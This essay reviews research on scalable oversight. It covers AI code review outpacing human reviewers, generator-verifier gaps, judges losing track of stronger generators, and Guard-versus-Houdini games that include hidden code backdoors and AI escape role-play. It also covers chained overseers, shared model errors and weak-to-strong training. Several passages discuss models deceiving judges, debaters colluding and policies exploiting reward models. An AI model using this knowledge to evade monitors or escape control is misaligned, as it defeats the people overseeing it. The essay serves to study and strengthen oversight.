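Software companies usually can't wait months for experts to read their work, so much of it gets less review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging.

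By April 2026, the company's developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, 2.09 times as many as the 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of the increase associated with a developer's own AI use was smaller, at 1.46 times, because output was also rising across the whole company.

Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing code grew 1.5 times. The table applies the study's shares to every 100 pull requests at the start. The results are approximate because the volume and review figures may not use the same baseline months.

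| Pull requests | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more code than before, but about nine times as many changes received no human review. The number of changes with a written comment rose only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

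He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures can miss defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code.

Stable revert rates can't show whether AI reviewers check as well as people do. They could mean that automated review caught the errors human reviewers would have, that the code contained fewer errors, or that more errors went unnoticed, since developers revert a change only after somebody finds a problem with it. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on its use of coding tools, and the study had no random assignment.

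Studies of other software projects give mixed evidence on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source changes written by people with AI received no outside review or comment. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on both AI-written and other code. AI-written changes were also typically about 8 percentage points less likely to receive a human review, but this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from people.

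To separate ability from capacity, a company could have experienced engineers reread a random sample of merged changes that only an automated reviewer had checked. This would show how many of the accepted changes were defective, including those that nobody had yet found a reason to revert. Repeating the audit with each new generation of coding and reviewing models would show whether automated review was keeping up with the code, and each audit would need only a fixed amount of expert time.

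## Extrapolating the trends to superhuman systems

Experts can eventually check whether a proof or a code change is correct. But if an AI system becomes more capable than every judge people trust, nobody will be able to grade its answers reliably, so any forecast has to extend trends from weaker systems. The relative GV-gap could keep rising with pretraining compute. A fixed judge could catch fewer and fewer of the errors that stronger generators make. Or judges and generators could both improve, with the outcome depending on which improves faster. The illustrative calculations for these three extrapolations use made-up growth rates.

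### If the relative gap keeps rising

Song and colleagues conjectured that a base model's relative GV-gap rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The relative gap can't exceed 100%, so the trend can't stay linear indefinitely.

Suppose the relative gap starts at 14%, close to the largest Qwen-2 model's result on GSM8K, and at first rises by 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Several curves can start this way.

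| Tenfold increases in compute | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Curve levelling off at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 19% | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 29% | 36% | 24% |
| 6 | 44% | 66% | 28% |
| 10 | 64% | 91% | 29% |

After one tenfold increase, the curves are less than 2 points apart, which is too little to notice in data as uneven as Song and colleagues'. After six tenfold increases, their predictions range from 28% to 66%. The straight line would take about 17 tenfold increases to reach 100%, so knowing the upper limit doesn't help predict when the line will bend.

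If verifiers don't get better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the curve will level off well before 100%. As a generator's accuracy approaches 100%, the relative gain from a fixed verifier approaches 1 − *F* ÷ TPR, which is 67% when TPR ÷ *F* is 3. The trend comes from base models checking their own answers, and it was less consistent after post-training.

### If a fixed judge faces stronger generators

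In Zhou and colleagues' grid, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Human judges are also nearly fixed, because their abilities change far more slowly than those of AI systems and their time is limited.

Extending this trend requires assuming a level at which TNR stops falling. Suppose TPR stays at 0.95, and each generation of generators halves the distance between TNR and a floor of 0.10. Suppose also that the generator's error rate on a fixed set of tasks halves with each generation. The last column is based instead on the assumption that people give each generation harder tasks, so that its error rate stays at 40%.

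| Generation | TNR | Errors before filtering | Errors among accepted answers | Errors among accepted answers, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 20% | 14% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10% | 8% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5% | 4% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 38% |

On the fixed tasks, accepted answers become more reliable even though the judge eventually contributes almost nothing, but on harder tasks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong doubles. A developer who tracked only the fixed tasks would see steady improvement and could miss the judge's decline.

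The judge becomes useless when its TNR falls to 1 − TPR. If it accepts 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, its verdicts carry no information, even though its TNR is still 5%. Whether TNR levels off above that point probably depends on the task. A program that fails a test and a Lean proof with an invalid step are easy to reject however capable the generator is, so the floor depends on the share of remaining errors that the judge can always catch.

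### If judges and generators improve together

When both the judge and the generator change, the odds that the judge catches an error are easier to work with than the TNR. A TNR of 0.68 gives odds of about 2.1 to 1. Suppose each new generation of judges multiplies these odds by 1.8, while each new generation of generators halves them. The odds then shrink by a tenth per generation, and TNR falls to 0.43 after ten generations. If judges instead double the odds and generators divide them by 1.8, TNR rises to 0.86 over the same period.

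After one generation, TNR would go from 0.68 to 0.66 in the first case and to 0.70 in the second. With 500 wrong answers per generation, the change would have a standard error of about 0.03, so researchers couldn't yet tell whether TNR was falling or rising.

People may trust only judges that are a generation older than the system being judged. In this example, that delay would lower the starting TNR from 0.68 to 0.54 but would not add to the decline in later generations. A small difference between the two rates matters more in the long run than a constant delay. Reward-model experiments give mixed evidence about these rates. Larger judges usually helped, but larger policies outpaced a judge of fixed size only in some settings.

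### Measuring the two rates in games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how both sides' skills change with general ability. In their games, a "Guard" model oversees a "Houdini" model that tries to defeat the oversight. They matched every Guard against every Houdini and gave each model two Elo ratings, *E*_G as a Guard and *E*_H as a Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

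1 ÷ [1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)].

For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They modelled the relationship between a game rating *E* and general ability *g* as a sloping line with a flat section at each end:

- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is at most *g*₁, because the model is too weak to play.
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂.
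- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is at least *g*₂, because more ability no longer helps.

Engels and colleagues first tested this curve on a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs that played each other. The ratings roughly followed the expected shape and levelled off once the programs found the best strategy. For the oversight games, they dropped one or both of the curve's flat sections if the data didn't justify them.

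The table lists the four oversight games. The last column is the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | Guard's task | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
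| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

These percentages come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no pair in the experiments was 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that no rating levels off.

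The estimated success rate for debate, 51.7%, is much higher than the others but barely above the 50% a judge would achieve by guessing. More encouragingly, on three of the four debate datasets, judges improved with general ability and debaters did not. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. However, each dataset supplied only 20 questions, and the setup assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. More advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

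Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes. In this game, a Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed the original tests but gave a wrong output for one chosen input. Stronger Houdinis succeeded more often, but Guards were no more likely to miss their working backdoors than those of weaker Houdinis, so the slopes don't show that stronger models hide faults better. This differs from the fall in TNR in Zhou and colleagues' grid, perhaps because Engels and colleagues' backdoors were simple and often obvious to people. The game also didn't penalize Guards for false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would have won every time.

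In Wargames, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI escaped. Stronger Houdinis used much the same strategies as weaker ones, which may explain why they won no more often. The lack of improvement could therefore reflect the limits of the role-play, so it is weak evidence about whether more capable systems would be better at actually escaping.

### Chains of overseers

Developers could use a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that model to oversee the next, instead of having the weak model oversee a much stronger one directly. A comment on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* proposes the first step of this chain, arguing that current models are aligned enough to monitor the next generation.

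Engels and colleagues model this as a series of *n* games, all of which the Guards must win. Let *D* be the total difference in general ability, and let *b* be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. If both skills rise by one point for each point of general ability, the chance of success is

[1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *b*)/400)]^(−*n*).

More steps make each game easier, but they also add chances to fail. With *D* at 500 and *b* at 200, the chance of success is 15% with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. With *D* at 1,000 and *b* at 600, it rises from 9% with one step to 62% with six. Chaining therefore helps a lot only if overseers have a large advantage over equally capable opponents, and a single step is best if they have none.

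A success rate that sounds high may still be too low if developers have to repeat the process for each new system. Engels and colleagues calculate a "half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If one failure means permanent loss of control and each attempt has a 5% chance of failure, the half-life is between 13 and 14 attempts.

The formula treats a Guard's win as making the overseen model trustworthy enough to be the next Guard. But the games tested only whether a Guard could defeat a Houdini once, not whether it could correct the Houdini's behaviour for later use. Engels and colleagues also measured individual steps rather than whole chains, and they acknowledge that errors could build up or fade if the steps depend on each other.

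### Errors that models share

One likely source of dependence is that models make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

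For example, two independent models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree 65% of the time, mostly because both would be right. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped models by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

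Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the reference answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. This held after adjusting for the judged model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

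These results make the second extrapolation more worrying, because a judge from another developer may share more of the generator's blind spots as both improve. They also suggest that chained oversight could work less well than tests with unrelated models imply, since each model in a chain may have learned from the one before it. But the study shows only a correlation. To establish a cause, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

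Repeating the test with current models will require very accurate answer keys. When two models both correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, the test counts a shared mistake. With four options per question and 2% of keys wrong, two otherwise independent models would have a measured similarity of about 0.01 if their true accuracy were 50%, but 0.31 if it were 96%. Goel and colleagues' questions were still hard for the models they tested, so wrong keys probably explain little of their trend, but wrong keys could create a strong false trend among models near the frontier.

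### Training on a weaker judge's labels

A weak judge may still be useful if the stronger model learns what the judge was trying to reward instead of copying its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models related to GPT-4, whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The measure of success was

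gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor is 60% accurate, a student trained on its labels is 70% accurate, and a student trained on correct labels is 80% accurate, then the weakly supervised student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but whether larger students recovered more of the performance gap depended on the task. Across 22 language benchmarks, the share recovered rose with student size and often exceeded 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it fell as students grew. In reward modelling, which is itself a verification task, the share was usually around 10%.

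Burns and colleagues also tried a method that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Chaining models of increasing size improved results on chess but helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

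Later work helps explain when the method succeeds. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. Their average results imply that students recovered about 46% of the gap, and students gained more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. This benefit could shrink if models' errors continue to become more alike. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main theoretical limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective, and recommends not training the student for too long on weak labels. This fits Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling results, in which the accuracy of students much stronger than their supervisors often began to fall before they had seen all the labels once.

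Burns and colleagues give two reasons their test may be easier than supervising superhuman systems. Their models had learned from human text, which already contained examples of good performance on these tasks. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's errors. Researchers also could not calculate the share recovered for a task that lacks correct labels. Jan Leike, a co-author, had warned in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that relying mainly on generalisation, without evaluating the results, amounts to "flying blind".

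### Is evaluation generally easier than generation?

Leike hoped that people could continue to evaluate AI systems' work with help from other AI systems. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas, including formal problems, sports, consumer products and most jobs. If this also holds for alignment research, people could have AI systems do most of that research and concentrate on checking it.

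One of his examples is the peer-review experiment at NeurIPS, where two committees agreed on 77% of decisions even though reviewing a paper takes only about 12 hours and writing one takes more than 1,000. But if each committee accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would agree on 62.5%, so 77% is only about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision.

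Leike's formal examples are selective as well. By definition, problems in the class NP have solutions that are easy to check, so they can't show that most problems are easier to check than to solve. Generation is sometimes clearly easier than verification. A programmer can easily write a program that obviously stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops. The usual reply is that a reviewer doesn't need such an algorithm and can reject any program that is too hard to check.

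Leike proposes the same policy for AI research. If a model can't provide evidence that its work is sound, people should reject the work, even if the model is right. This policy lowers the true positive rate in exchange for a higher true negative rate. It protects against work that reviewers know they can't check, but not against flawed work that looks sound to them.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei argues that a task is easier to train AI on when people agree on what counts as a good solution, when checks are fast, accurate and easy to run in large numbers, and when solutions can receive graded scores. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He also notes that some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking whether a new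 diet is healthy takes years, though anyone can propose one in seconds.

Preparation, such as writing an answer key or thorough software tests, can make checking easier. But if Wei is right, developers will make the fastest progress where good checks already exist, so the tasks that remain for superhuman systems will increasingly be ones with poor checks, as in the harder-tasks column of the fixed-judge example. Alignment research may include both tasks with good checks and tasks with poor ones. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that some parts of the research seem easier to evaluate than others.

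AI safety researcher John Wentworth is much more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who in Wentworth's reading thinks verification is generally easy. Wentworth argues that most of the goods in his house have faults that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to have the same kind of hidden faults, though he doesn't rule out that delegation could succeed.

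Replies to Wentworth's post argue that verification may be hard and still be easier than doing the work. A buyer who can't find every fault in a refrigerator still gets a better one than they could build. This is a good argument for delegating ordinary work, where a mostly good product is enough. It is less reassuring if a single hidden fault could be catastrophic, and the replies disagree about how often people would need such high assurance.

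The case for delegation is strongest when an AI assistant finds the faults. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that it is much easier for a person to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it. But confirming reported bugs doesn't show that there are no others. If an assistant has a 90% chance of finding each of ten independent bugs, it has only a 35% chance of finding them all.

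A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that optimising research to impress a human reviewer during training also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Leike acknowledges that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. For instance, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would probably miss it. He still expects imperfect measures to remain useful for a while. In the reward-model experiments, policies improved at first and later learned to exploit their judges, which supports both the objection and Leike's expectation.

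Most of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks people will delegate and whether the system doing them will try to mislead its judge. Trends from honest mistakes on mathematics questions can't settle either point.

### How far the data reach

The strongest models in the main experiments are now well behind the frontier. GPT-4o, a verifier in Zhou and colleagues' grid, scores 128.8 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The strongest model in Engels and colleagues' games was also a version of GPT-4o. Applying either study's findings even to current systems is therefore an extrapolation, though researchers can now test it.

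More recent studies cover only part of this distance. Pandit and colleagues used generators from a single period, and Kirgis and colleagues studied only two research questions.

Each trend also covers few generations. Comparing model sizes released together, as Song and colleagues mostly did, can't replace comparing successive generations, which also differ in training data and methods. In Engels and colleagues' games, if the difference between the Guard's and Houdini's slopes were wrong by 0.5, extrapolating by 400 points would change the predicted difference in ratings by 200 points, enough to turn a 50% chance of winning into 24%.

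Researchers can measure TNR only on tasks that people or programs can already grade, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train on. Verifiers may do worse on questions nobody can grade, and no benchmark with an answer key can show how much worse.

### Observations that would tell the extrapolations apart

The grid already suggested for proofs, with several generations of judges and generators, would also be the best test here. The extrapolations are compatible in principle, because an old judge can fall behind newer generators while each new judge keeps up with generators of its own generation. The grid would test both, since it includes old judges paired with newer generators as well as pairs from the same generation.

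To test whether the relative gap keeps rising, researchers could have new base models judge their own answers, using Song and colleagues' prompts and measures. A lasting rise would require TPR ÷ *F* to rise too. Researchers would need to report results for post-trained models separately, because those models may already correct errors while answering.

Testing the fixed-judge extrapolation requires one unchanged model to judge answers from each new generation of models. Qwen2.5-72B would be a good choice because its weights are public and its earlier results are available. If its TNR levelled off clearly above 1 − TPR, it could still detect some errors, but if its TNR fell to 1 − TPR, it would reject wrong answers no more often than correct ones. Recording the judge's scores as well as its verdicts would show whether it had only become more lenient.

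To compare how fast judges and generators improve, researchers should have each new judge grade answers from other developers' models of the same generation, at matched difficulty. If the true positive rate stayed constant, a rising true negative rate would mean that judges were improving faster, and a falling rate would mean that generators were improving faster. Testing each judge on the next generation of generators would be more relevant to chained oversight, where the trusted model is always weaker than the model it oversees.

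Researchers could then repeat the grid with generators instructed to hide a flaw in some answers and leave the rest correct. Including correct answers would prevent a judge from winning by rejecting everything, as it could in Backdoor Code. If judges still caught honest mistakes as generators improved but missed more of the hidden flaws, forecasts from ordinary benchmarks would overestimate how well judges can check systems that try to deceive them.
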